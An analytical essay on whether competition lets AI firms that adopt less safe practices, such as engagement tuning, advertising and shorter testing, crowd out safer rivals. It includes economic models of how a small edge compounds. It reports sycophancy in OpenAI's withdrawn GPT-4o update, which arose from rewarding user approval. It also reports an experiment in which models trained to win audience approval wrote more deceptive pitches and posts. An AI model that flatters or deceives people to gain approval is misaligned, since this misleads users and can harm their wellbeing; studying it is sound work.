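# When Less Safe Practices Let AI Firms Crowd Out Safer Rivals

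## What the claim says and what it requires

Companies that build general-purpose AI systems compete for users, revenue, investment and a technical lead. Some of their choices affect both how well they compete and how much harm their products cause, such as how long to test a model before release, how hard to try to keep users in conversation, and whether to carry advertising. A common worry in AI governance is that competition pushes all of these choices toward the riskier option. If that option brings in slightly more money or lets a firm move slightly faster, firms that take it outgrow firms that refuse, until those that refuse close down or take it too.

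This worry predates AI. *Corporate Social Responsibility Through an Economic Lens* (Reinhardt, Stavins and Vietor, 2008) asked whether firms in a competitive market can keep sacrificing profits in the social interest, especially to protect the environment. Some AI specialists now think they mostly cannot. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, one anonymous respondent expected market forces to push firms to release models even when people inside the firm think outsized harm is probable. Another named competition as a major reason why chatbots tell users whatever keeps them talking. These opinions are about the outcome, and they leave open whether each step leading to it would happen.

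Suppose two chatbot firms have the same model, price and number of users. One tunes its product for engagement, or how often and how long people use it. Its chatbot flatters users a little, ends replies with a teaser and sends a reminder after a day without use. The other firm refuses to do this. Suppose the engagement firm earns 3 per cent more in the first year and spends the money on computing power and staff. Its next model is then slightly better in ways unrelated to flattery, and even users who dislike flattery start to switch. Some years later, the safer firm can no longer pay for a competitive model and either shuts down or starts to flatter users too.

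A few terms will recur. A *less safe practice* is a way of building, testing, releasing or funding a product that raises expected harm to users or others compared with an available alternative. The *edge* is the extra revenue or capability that a firm gains from the practice, relative to a rival that refuses it. (AI companies often publish revenue as a *run rate*, recent revenue scaled up to a full year, which can differ a good deal from what they earn in an actual year. That matters when anyone tries to measure an edge.)

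### Four links, and what would break them

The story about the two chatbots requires four things to be true: the less safe practice gives a firm an advantage, the advantage compounds, the safer firm cannot offset it, and the safer firm then exits or adopts the practice itself. If each had a 70 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance of all four being true would be about 24 per cent.

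The edge may not exist, because users dislike the practice. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 participants a selection from 30 decision problems. Some could consult an ordinary chatbot, and others a version instructed to be more sycophantic, meaning to flatter and agree more. Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. They were also less willing to use it again, though that effect was statistically weak. Across 102 other models from 17 companies, Conlon and Schwardmann found no rise in sycophancy over time. However, the ordinary chatbot already gave 63 per cent more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. The experiment is therefore evidence that more flattery stops attracting users somewhere near its present level, but not that a chatbot with no flattery would keep its users.

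An advantage *compounds* when having it helps a firm to extend it. If compounding is strong enough, the market may *tip*, or move towards a single dominant firm. The usual mechanism is reinvestment, in which profitable firms spend their profits on growth and growth brings more profit. The evidence for this in ordinary industries is thin. Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017), in *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?*, followed American firms that started in 2004 through their first eight years. They found that relative profitability had a negligible effect on which firms grew and no significant effect on which survived. In the earlier studies of manufacturers that they review, profitability explains about 5 per cent of the variation in growth. AI may be different, since a lead there could also compound through data and computing power, but that would have to be shown.

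Even if a less careful firm's advantage compounds, a safer rival may offset it with lower costs, better engineers, patient investors or customers who pay for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models the last of these. Businesses that build on an AI model bear costs when it misbehaves, so they will pay more for access to a safer one, and the provider invests in safety to charge them more. Competition among those businesses generally increases this investment. The main analysis has only one AI provider, though, so it leaves out the case that matters most here, in which a safer provider competes with a less careful one whose product is cheaper or faster.

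The last link fails if the safer firm can stay in business with a small market share. Whether it can depends on the *frontier cost*, the spending a firm needs to keep its product among the most capable, however few customers it has. An AI firm with a twentieth of the users still has to pay for the whole training run. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars and reports that it has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. On that trend, the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A firm that loses market share may therefore be unable to compete at all, unless investors cover the gap or it settles for a less capable product in a niche.

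### Losing the firm or losing the practice

*Selection* here means a change in what a market supplies because some firms or practices grow and others shrink, whether or not anyone intended it. It can act on firms, when a safer company fails and its customers move to a less safe rival. It can also act on practices, when a safer company survives but gives up its safer practice through *matching*, which means adopting a rival's less safe practice to stay competitive.

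Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, described both routes using the example of child labour. If children's work is cheaper, a firm that hires children can cut its prices, and its competitors must then hire children too or go out of business. In a milder version, which needs no threat of bankruptcy, owners value ethical conduct and, as with most goods, choose more of it when they are richer. A rival's lower prices reduce their income, so they choose less of it. Firms with comfortable profits, such as those with a famous brand, can resist the pressure for longer.

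Matching is easy to miss because a count of surviving firms doesn't reveal it. It may also be the more common way for less safe practices to spread. In *Productivity, market selection, and corporate growth*, Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015) found that changes inside firms contributed more to productivity growth in French, German, British and American manufacturing than shifts of market share between firms did. The finding concerns productivity rather than safety, but it is a reason to watch what existing AI companies do as closely as which of them survive.

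The distinction also affects which remedies work. Funding that keeps a safer firm in business achieves little if the firm adopts its rivals' less safe practices anyway. A *unilateral commitment*, a safety promise that one firm makes without any guarantee that its rivals will do the same, lets those rivals keep the advantage they gain from such practices. A *common rule*, which binds every competing firm, removes that advantage if it is enforced.

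Not all economists accept that fiercer competition leads to matching. Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, showed that under fairly weak assumptions it makes no difference to conduct. A simplified version of their model shows why. A firm sets a price *p* and a level of care *a*. Care costs the firm *c(a)* per unit. Buyers who prefer less care behave as if it added *φ(a)* to the price, so sales depend on the net price *n* = *p* + *φ(a)*. The owners also value the good that care does, at *s·W(a)* per unit sold. Their total gain per unit is then

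*n* − *φ(a)* − *c(a)* + *s·W(a)*.

If the net price is fixed, sales are fixed too, so the best level of care is the one that maximizes the last three terms, and it does not depend on demand. When competition is stronger, taking care loses the firm more customers, but the firm also makes less profit on each one, and the two effects cancel.

The result depends on the firm being free to cut its price to make up for its care, so it fails when prices are rigid. It also fails when a highly ethical firm would lose money by acting as it prefers. Dewatripont and Tirole find that such a firm ends up mimicking its less ethical rivals. Both conditions look relevant to AI. The maker of a free chatbot cannot cut its price to compensate users for less flattery, and a firm facing a high frontier cost may have little room above break-even. The disagreement with Shleifer arises because he assumes that owners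 care less about conduct as they get poorer, while in the model above *s* stays fixed.

### Why nobody has to intend it

The claim does not require executives to be greedy or reckless. The economist Armen Alchian made the classic argument in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), where he pointed out that firms facing an uncertain future cannot know which action will maximise profit. Their survival depends on the profit they actually make, whether it came from foresight, habit or luck.

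In Alchian's illustration, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road that is can predict where people will still be driving later, although no traveller planned anything. If the petrol stations were moved to another road, the pattern of traffic would change without any traveller changing course.

In another example, wages rise and every businessman, when asked, says he has not adjusted his workforce. All of them may be telling the truth. Firms that happened to use less labour now have lower costs and survive more often, so the average firm uses less labour than before. By the same reasoning, every AI company could truthfully deny having traded safety for revenue while the average product became less safe.

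Alchian then allowed for firms that learn. Because they are unsure what works, they copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, and sometimes they copy it badly and find something new by accident. In this analogy, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection. Firms can therefore match a rival's practices without being cynical. For example, a product team might see that the market leader's chatbot sends reminders and add them to its own, regarding them as ordinary good design.

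People who use the argument also tend to forget its limits. A firm needs only positive profits to survive, so a safer firm that is profitable but earns less than its rival need not disappear. Someone has to try a practice before it can spread. And success may be luck. Alchian borrowed a calculation from the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off to toss coins, each pair playing until the early winner loses the lead. After ten years of eight-hour days, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. There are only a handful of leading AI companies to observe, so it is hard to tell from one company's lead which of its practices put it ahead.

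### The safety that competition leaves out

Firms do plenty of safety work for commercial reasons. If a coding assistant deletes customers' files, its maker will fix the fault to avoid losing those customers. Allan Dafoe, a researcher in AI governance, has therefore suggested treating safety, for this purpose, as a residual, meaning what is left after counting its contribution to performance. Competition encourages safety work that helps a firm compete. The claim about crowding out concerns the rest, and a large safety budget does not show that a firm is doing the remaining work.

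Much of that remainder protects people who are not customers. *External harm* falls on people other than the seller and the buyer, such as when someone uses an image generator to make sexual pictures of a person who never agreed to them. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) says that the public typically bears the harm from AI disinformation, and that the organisations that deploy the systems answer for it only if a court finds them liable. A buyer has little selfish reason to pay to prevent such harm. Extra testing against it still takes time, and Bengio and colleagues note that a firm that delays a release to run more tests risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

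Worse conduct can raise demand even when it harms the buyer, although a market should correct this more easily than harm to others, since the buyer can leave. Dewatripont and Tirole give two reasons. Buyers may be poorly informed about what they are getting, or they may give too much weight to the present, as with patients whose doctors overprescribe opioids, where sales rise and the patients are worse off. Engagement tuning could raise demand in either way.

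People disagree about how much the claim depends on external harm. One view is that without such harm, competition would provide the safety that buyers want, which may be less than a regulator would like but is not a market failure. Dafoe has replied that a close contest can reduce safety even when only the contestants are in danger, because each accepts more risk to keep up and each one's effort lowers the other's chance of winning. Formal models of technology races make this idea precise.

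### Advertising and engagement as test cases

Firms that skimp on safety tests rarely announce it, and the harm may be rare or slow to appear. Advertising and engagement tuning are better documented. Some search engines and social networks that refuse advertising have competed with rivals that depend on it, so researchers can examine how the refusal affected them. The harm in these cases falls largely on users, who can leave. If safer firms struggle even there, they are less likely to succeed where the harm falls on people who don't use the product.

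Neither practice is unsafe in itself. Advertising pays for services that many people could not otherwise afford, and someone who returns every day to a good language tutor is engaged and better off. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares online content to food at a party. A host who refills an empty bowl does guests a favour if it held salad, but perhaps a disservice if it held crisps. In the paper's model, each user has an impulsive self, which continues to the next item whenever the last one appealed to it, and a reflective self, which decides whether to visit at all. The model treats the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones.

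Some invented numbers show how the model works. Let each item be worth 1.5 to the reflective self and cost 1 in time, and let the reflective self have had enough after ten items on average. Those ten items bring a net gain of 5. If impulse carries the user on from any item with probability one half, the average visit runs one item too long, for 11 items and a net gain of 4. Now the platform makes its content more tempting:

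| Chance that impulse carries the user on | Average items per visit | Net gain to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 19, if the user came | −4, so the user stays away |

Engagement climbs while the user's gain shrinks, and then the user quits altogether, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey". If the platform had instead kept temptation at its original level and made its content satisfying for longer, so that the reflective self wanted 20 items rather than 10, the average visit would have grown to 21 items and the user's gain to 9. Both changes lengthen visits at first, so a company that tracks only visit length cannot tell them apart and may adopt a less safe practice while trying to please its users.

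## How much a less safe practice earns

OpenAI made a mistake of this kind in April 2025. It changed ChatGPT's training in a way that made the chatbot more agreeable, and the new version did well in trials. OpenAI released it to all users on a Friday and had decided by Sunday to withdraw it. The company has published two accounts of what happened. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The three accounts explain why a less safe practice can look attractive from inside a company, but they give much less information about how large the gain was.

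### The flattering update

The update changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company makes such updates by first training the model on examples of ideal responses, then using reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. One signal might reflect whether an answer is correct and another whether users like it, and the weight on each shapes how the chatbot behaves.

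For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies, which can favour replies that agree with the user. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy.

Engineers made many versions and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then ran A/B tests, giving different users different versions at the same time. A version that employees called HH stood out. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

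The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and thought that it prolonged conversations too much and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI's checks before launch did not include a test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The testers had only their impressions as evidence against HH, and OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Complaints started right away. When one user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

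The A/B test therefore found a short-run gain in daily use, but none of the three accounts gives its size. It is unknown whether the gain would have lasted, because the complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not have been typical, and the company withdrew HH before it could learn whether other users would keep coming back.

OpenAI also gave up less flattery than the withdrawal suggests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that the version it restored, from late March, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly admitted that the problem went back further than one release, and called the chatbot's manner "sycophant-y and annoying". Restoring an even older version would have been a quick way to remove more of the flattery, but it would also have lost the March version's improvements in maths, science and coding, which OpenAI wanted to keep.

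In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Some users found it cold. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange", telling employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His goals included raising daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

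The 5 per cent target covers everything OpenAI might do to attract people, so it doesn't measure how many users OpenAI lost by using the safer model. But it suggests that executives will treat a few per cent of daily users as an emergency.

More use is not always good for the user. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month and found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though this may be because unhappy people use it more. Still, the Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died.

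### Whether people return to flattery

Academic experiments report effect sizes that the companies have not published. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people liked a chatbot less when it flattered them more than usual. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead compared a chatbot that takes the user's side in a personal dispute with one that tells the user they are in the wrong.

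They ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, people imagined themselves as the poster in a dispute from an online forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum readers had decided the poster was in the wrong. Each participant read one reply that either supported them or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a modified GPT-4o over eight exchanges. Afterwards they rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to use the model again for similar questions.

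In the live conversations, people who had talked to the flattering version rated their likelihood of returning about 0.6 points, or 13 per cent, higher. They also rated the quality of its responses 9 per cent higher and trusted it more. The flattery also left them 25 per cent more convinced that they had been in the right and 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received support.

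The 13 per cent is a difference in stated intentions after a single interaction. It doesn't measure whether people return or keep returning. The comparison is also extreme. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". A company would be unlikely to sell that as its safer product. A more realistic one might ask how the other person saw the argument. The experiments had no neutral version, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement. The figure therefore probably overstates what flattery gains over a tactful, balanced rival.

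The two studies also compared different levels of flattery. Across 11 models, Cheng and colleagues found that AI affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did, and their flattering chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do. They were therefore comparing roughly today's level of flattery with much less of it, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann started from today's level and added more. Together, the results suggest that flattery attracts users up to about the present level and puts them off beyond it, though this is tentative because the two teams used different tasks. If so, a firm gains little by flattering more than its rivals but may lose customers by flattering much less.

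### Training models to win an audience

*Moloch's Bargain*, by Batu El and James Zou at Stanford, tests what happens when developers train models to win an audience's approval in general, not just through flattery. It records the audience's choices rather than its intentions. El and Zou used two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, played an audience of 20 characters, who compared two messages at a time and picked the one they preferred.

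In the simpler of two training methods, El and Zou kept the message that most of the audience preferred and trained the model to write more like it. In the other, the model also learned to predict what the audience would say about each message. They then pitted each trained model against its untrained original, on products, candidates and stories that it had not seen. A model that had learned nothing useful would win half the time. GPT-4o checked the messages for false or misleading claims. With the second method, the results were:

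| Task and model | Gain in win rate over 50% (points) | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, a pitch for a watch case claimed that it was made of silicone, which the product description never mentions. (The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. Those numbers come from different training methods, and the first is a gain in points over a 50 per cent win rate.)

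The gain appeared with people as well as simulated buyers. El and Zou asked survey respondents which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy, and the respondents chose the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 per cent. But the respondents spent no money, and they had no chance to buy elsewhere next time if a product disappointed them.

On these figures, little of the gain depends on deception. Suppose a seller using the trained Llama model found the 2.6 per cent of pitches that were deceptive and replaced them with honest ones of average appeal. Even if every deceptive pitch would have won its contest, the seller would lose only about one percentage point of the gain in win rate and keep nearly five. The same calculation for Qwen's social media posts gives a loss of about two points out of seven and a half. GPT-4o may have missed subtler deception,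 and checking costs something. But a firm that trains its model on customers' reactions and then filters out false claims seems to give up far less than a firm that refuses such training.

The experiment also suggests that the gain would be temporary. When El and Zou set models trained by the two methods against each other, they nearly tied, with average differences of 0.2 points in sales, 1.2 in elections and 1.6 on social media. A seller gains from training its model this way only until its competitors do the same. Sales would then divide roughly as before, but with more deception from every seller.

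### Advertising in ChatGPT

Earnings from advertising are easier to measure because ads bring in money directly. In January 2026, *OpenAI CFO says annualized revenue crosses $20 billion in 2025* reported that the company had decided to start showing ads to some American users to help pay for the high cost of developing its technology. The ads appeared below ChatGPT's answers for free users and for subscribers to ChatGPT Go, one of its paid plans. More than 600 advertisers had taken part within two months of the launch, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *OpenAI ad pilot surpasses $100M run rate within weeks of launch*. eMarketer's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate* reported that OpenAI claimed an annual pace of $100 million in ad revenue in March.

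In May, OpenAI opened a system that lets small businesses buy ads themselves. On 31 August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced that the annualized run rate of ChatGPT ads had reached $1 billion, less than 200 days after launch. In early December, the company's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, put it at $2 billion before the holiday shopping period and $3 billion after Cyber Monday (30 November), according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

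OpenAI's other revenue was also growing quickly. The company's total annualized revenue was about $25 billion at the end of February, according to The Standard's *OpenAI tops US25 billion in annualized revenue The Information reports*, and was about to pass $40 billion in mid-August, according to Semafor's *OpenAI annual revenue set to top $40 billion* (2026). The research firm Sacra now puts it at $50 billion.

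| Time in 2026 | Advertising run rate | Total run rate, approximate | Advertising as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | $0.1 billion | $25 billion | 0.4% |
| August | $1 billion | $40 billion | 2.5% |
| Before the holidays | $2 billion | $50 billion | 4% |
| After Cyber Monday | $3 billion | $50 billion | 6% |

A rival identical to OpenAI except for advertising would therefore earn about 4 to 6 per cent less. The lower figure is the more cautious estimate because Friar's $3 billion may be a seasonal peak. It followed one of the busiest shopping days of the year, and Muppidi, a reporter at The Information, found that OpenAI calculates its total run rate from the latest four weeks of revenue.

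The edge is even smaller when measured by actual revenue over the year. Drawing straight lines between the reported run rates suggests that ads will bring in roughly $0.8 billion in 2026, a little over 2 per cent of the $35 billion in total revenue that OpenAI projects for the year. That is far below the $2.5 billion in ad revenue that the company said in April it expected for 2026, according to The Daily Upside.

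Nine months of growth make the gain from advertising look more durable than any gain measured for engagement, but advertisers may still be experimenting. In June, *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses* (Stan, 2026) reported that the price of a thousand ad views had fallen from $60 to $25 within weeks. In August, some advertising agencies were saying that the ads weren't performing, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). If they stay disappointed, they will presumably spend elsewhere. However, Axios (2026) cites a WPP Media projection that advertising in generative AI will reach $100 billion worldwide by 2030, with much of it going to OpenAI and Google.

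These shares also measure revenue from ads, not OpenAI's net gain from having them. Selling and delivering ads costs money, and some users may leave because of them, while others may pay for a subscription to avoid them. A firm that earns most of its revenue from consumers gives up more by refusing ads than one that sells mainly to businesses, such as Anthropic, which runs no ads. Sacra estimates that more than half of OpenAI's revenue comes from businesses, so ads make up at least 8 to 12 per cent of the rest.

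ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, and OpenAI argues that ads help keep it free. If so, a rival without ads forgoes the ad revenue and must also limit free use or find another way to pay for it. OpenAI also says that it labels ads clearly, that ads do not influence answers and that advertisers cannot see private conversations.

The system's design gives the claim about answers some support. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes a system in which the code and models that choose ads are separate from those that write answers. Software turns the context of a conversation into search queries and looks for matching ads. A language model picks candidates, and an auction sets the placement and price. The winning ad appears below the reply, with a neutral introduction by a different model.

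This separation guards against the most obvious harm, in which ChatGPT recommends a product because the seller has paid. OpenAI still has an incentive to encourage longer conversations, or more conversations about things to buy, and that incentive could affect how it trains the model that writes the answers. The company also plans to explore "more native" ways for businesses to interact with users, which might make ads harder to tell apart from answers.

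If OpenAI is right that the ads do no harm, they aren't a less safe practice, and the 4 to 6 per cent is money that some rivals choose not to earn. Those rivals fall behind by the same amount whether or not the ads do harm.

### Releasing sooner

A firm that tests less can start selling a new model earlier. It also frees staff and computing power for other work, and it may win customers who would otherwise have signed up with a competitor. How much an earlier release is worth depends on how much better the new model is than the one it replaces, since the old model keeps earning money during testing.

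Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company releases four models a year, each of which brings in 10 per cent more a month than the last. Cutting two weeks of testing from each release gains half a month of that extra revenue per model. Over four releases, this comes to a fifth of a month's revenue, or about 1.7 per cent of a year's. If the company tests one model while it builds the next, each release comes two weeks earlier than it would have. If the next project has to wait for testing to finish, the time saved adds up, and after a year the company is eight weeks ahead.

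Real figures for this calculation are hard to find, and there seems to be no public measurement comparable to ChatGPT's ad revenue. OpenAI lists its pre-launch checks, which include automated tests, hands-on sessions with experts, attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour and A/B tests. The list doesn't include how long each check takes or how much revenue OpenAI loses while it waits.

A company would struggle to measure how much it gains by testing less and releasing sooner. It can't release the same model to the same market both early and late, the way it can show two versions of a chatbot to different users on the same day. Comparing companies doesn't help much either, because the one that releases first may have better engineers or a model that was easier to test. And if less testing leads to rare but serious failures, a company can't learn much about the damage from a few good years.

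OpenAI gained very little by releasing its GPT-4o update despite its testers' warning. Overruling them got the update out sooner, but the company had to withdraw it within days. It has since promised to treat problems such as deception as reasons to block a launch, and in some cases to run a trial with volunteers first, both of which could delay releases. But the update's flaw was excessive flattery, which users can see. OpenAI would have had much less commercial reason to act quickly if the update had instead made ChatGPT slightly more useful to criminals.

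## How a small advantage becomes a lost market

Suppose a less safe practice raises a firm's revenue by 5 per cent, about what advertising was worth to OpenAI in late 2026. If the firm has one rival that is otherwise identical, the two split the market about 51 to 49. The split stays there if the less safe firm pays the extra money to its shareholders. The safer firm loses the market only if the extra revenue helps its rival grow faster, and how quickly that happens depends more on how strongly extra revenue speeds growth than on the size of the initial edge.

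### A constant lead in growth

In the simplest case, the less safe firm always grows a little faster. Let *x* be its share of the market and *d* its lead in growth rate, so that *d* = 0.05 if its revenue grows at 25 per cent a year and the safer firm's at 20 per cent. Its share then follows the *replicator equation*, a standard tool of evolutionary game theory:

*dx/dt* = *d* · *x*(1 − *x*).

The left side is how fast the share rises. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) derives the equation for two kinds of trader by assuming that each kind's capital grows in proportion to its results. As in Alchian's argument, nobody has to optimise anything.

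The term *x*(1 − *x*) reaches its maximum of a quarter when the firms have equal market shares. With *d* = 0.05, the less safe firm can therefore gain at most 1.25 percentage points a year. Going from 50 to 90 per cent of the market means raising the ratio of its revenue to its rival's from 1 to 9. That ratio grows at rate *d*, so this takes (ln 9)/*d* years, or about 44 years. Going from 90 to 99 per cent takes about another 48 years.

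Adding more firms does not change the outcome. *The law of proportionate growth and its siblings* (2019) finds that when competitors' shares grow at each other's expense in this way, only the firm with the greatest advantage survives. But a five-point lead would have to last for decades, through many changes of product and management, to make the safer firm marginal.

The lead may also shrink as the less safe firm grows, for example because the remaining customers are those who most dislike its practice. If the lead fell to zero when the firm reached 70 per cent of the market, its share would stop growing there. In the model of traders, each kind has less of an advantage as it becomes more common, so both kinds can persist.

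So a small, constant edge is a weak threat. But the replicator equation takes *d* as given, and companies spend heavily to change their growth rates. *Dynamic Influence on Replicator Evolution for the Propagation of Competing Technologies* (2019) criticises earlier uses of the equation for leaving out such spending. If the leading firm can spend more, and that spending extends its lead, *d* grows over time.

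### A model with feedback

The following model is illustrative, and apart from the edge its numbers are invented. Let *R* be the ratio of the less safe firm's revenue to the safer firm's. Both firms spend the same proportion of their revenue on improving and selling their products, so *R* is also the ratio of their spending. In the next period, the ratio of their revenues is

*R*(*t*+1) = (1 + *e*) · *R*(*t*)^*k*.

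Here *e* is the edge, set at 0.05, and the firms start out equal, with *R*(0) = 1. A period is the time it takes for spending to affect sales, perhaps a year. The exponent *k* measures how strongly relative spending affects relative revenue. Ignoring the edge, a firm that spends 10 per cent more than its rival earns about 8 per cent more when *k* is 0.8, 10 per cent more when *k* is 1, and 15 per cent more when *k* is 1.5.

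Economists use the same exponent in the *Tullock contest*, a model of rivals who spend money or effort to win a prize. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines a contestant's chance of winning as proportional to its efficiency multiplied by its effort raised to a power. When the power is 1, the contest is a lottery in which twice the spending buys twice as many tickets. As the power grows very large, the contest approaches one that the biggest spender always wins. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls contests with a power above 1 "rich-rewarding" and those with a power below 1 "poor-rewarding". The model here uses shares of revenue instead of chances of winning.

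The less safe firm's share of the market develops as follows:

| Period | *k* = 0.8 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.2% | 51.2% | 51.2% |
| 5 | 54.1% | 56.1% | 65.6% |
| 8 | 55.1% | 59.6% | 91.7% |
| 10 | 55.4% | 62.0% | 99.6% |
| 20 | 56.0% | 72.6% | Almost 100% |
| 45 | 56.1% | 90.0% | Almost 100% |

When *k* is 0.8, part of the lead fades each period. Eventually the new 5 per cent only replaces what has faded, and the lead stops growing at about 56 to 44. The final ratio is (1 + *e*) raised to the power 1/(1 − *k*), which here is 1.05 to the fifth power, or 1.28. A slightly higher *k* produces a much larger final lead. The market settles at 62 to 38 when *k* is 0.9, and at 73 to 27 when it is 0.95.

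At *k* = 1, the firm keeps its whole lead from one period to the next, so the 5 per cent advantage compounds. The firm reaches 90 per cent of the market after about 45 periods, much as in the replicator equation. When *k* is above 1, the lead itself produces further gains. The firm passes 90 per cent in the eighteenth period if *k* is 1.1, and in the eighth if *k* is 1.5.

The size of the edge also matters less when feedback is strong. If the edge falls from 5 to 1 per cent, the less safe firm's final share at *k* = 0.8 drops from 56 to 51 per cent. At *k* = 1, the firm needs about 221 periods to reach a 90 per cent share. But at *k* = 1.5 it still reaches 90 per cent in the twelfth period, only four periods later than with the larger edge. A rule that made a less safe practice less profitable without banning it would therefore work well in a market where *k* = 0.8 but do little where *k*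 = 1.5.

Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023), in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, analyse a closely related model in which customers arrive one at a time. The chance that a customer picks a firm is proportional to the firm's attractiveness multiplied by its number of existing customers raised to a power. If the less safe firm's attractiveness is 1.05 and the safer firm's is 1, the end points are the same. The less safe firm's share approaches 56 per cent with a power of 0.8 and 100 per cent with a power of 1. With a power above 1, one firm's share approaches 100 per cent and the other firm eventually stops winning customers.

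The two models differ greatly in speed, though. Customers in Gottfried and Grosskinsky's model never leave, so a firm can overtake its rival only by attracting new ones. With a power of 1 and an edge of 5 per cent, the safer firm's customer base would have to grow by a factor of about 10^19 before its rival was nine times as large. The less safe firm is mathematically certain to win, but too late to matter commercially. Where customers rarely switch, a small edge matters less than in the illustrative model.

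### When staying in the race has a fixed price

A 44 per cent market share would comfortably sustain a firm in most industries, but it may not be enough where every competitor has the same large fixed costs. *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, a Brookings working paper, points out that training a leading model costs a great deal while serving one more user costs very little, so a firm's average cost falls as it grows. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, likewise find economies of scale that may concentrate the market further.

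Suppose each firm's frontier cost is 45 per cent of the whole market's revenue. Each firm starts with 50 per cent of the market and makes a profit. Even at *k* = 0.8, where the feedback is too weak to tip the market, the safer firm's share falls to 44.9 per cent in period 8. Its revenue no longer covers its frontier cost, so it leaves the market and its rival gets all of its customers.

This result depends heavily on the 45 per cent. The table gives the period in which the safer firm's revenue first falls below the frontier cost:

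| Frontier cost, as a share of market revenue | *k* = 0.8 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 40% | Never | 9 | 5 |
| 30% | Never | 18 | 6 |
| 20% | Never | 29 | 7 |

If feedback is weak, a modest fall in the frontier cost saves the safer firm permanently, but if feedback is strong, even cutting the cost by more than half keeps the firm going for only four more periods. The frontier cost is a share of market revenue, so it rises when spending on a leading model grows faster than sales and falls when sales grow faster. Two firms could therefore lose the same market share in different years, and only one of them might survive.

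Thin margins also strengthen the feedback, an effect the model leaves out. After the first period the less safe firm has 51.2 per cent of market revenue and the safer firm has 48.8. Once each has paid its 45, they have 6.2 and 3.8 left. The less safe firm's 5 per cent lead in revenue has become a lead of about 65 per cent in the money left for everything else, such as marketing, lower prices or a second research project. If that money drives growth, the safer firm will fall behind faster than the table shows.

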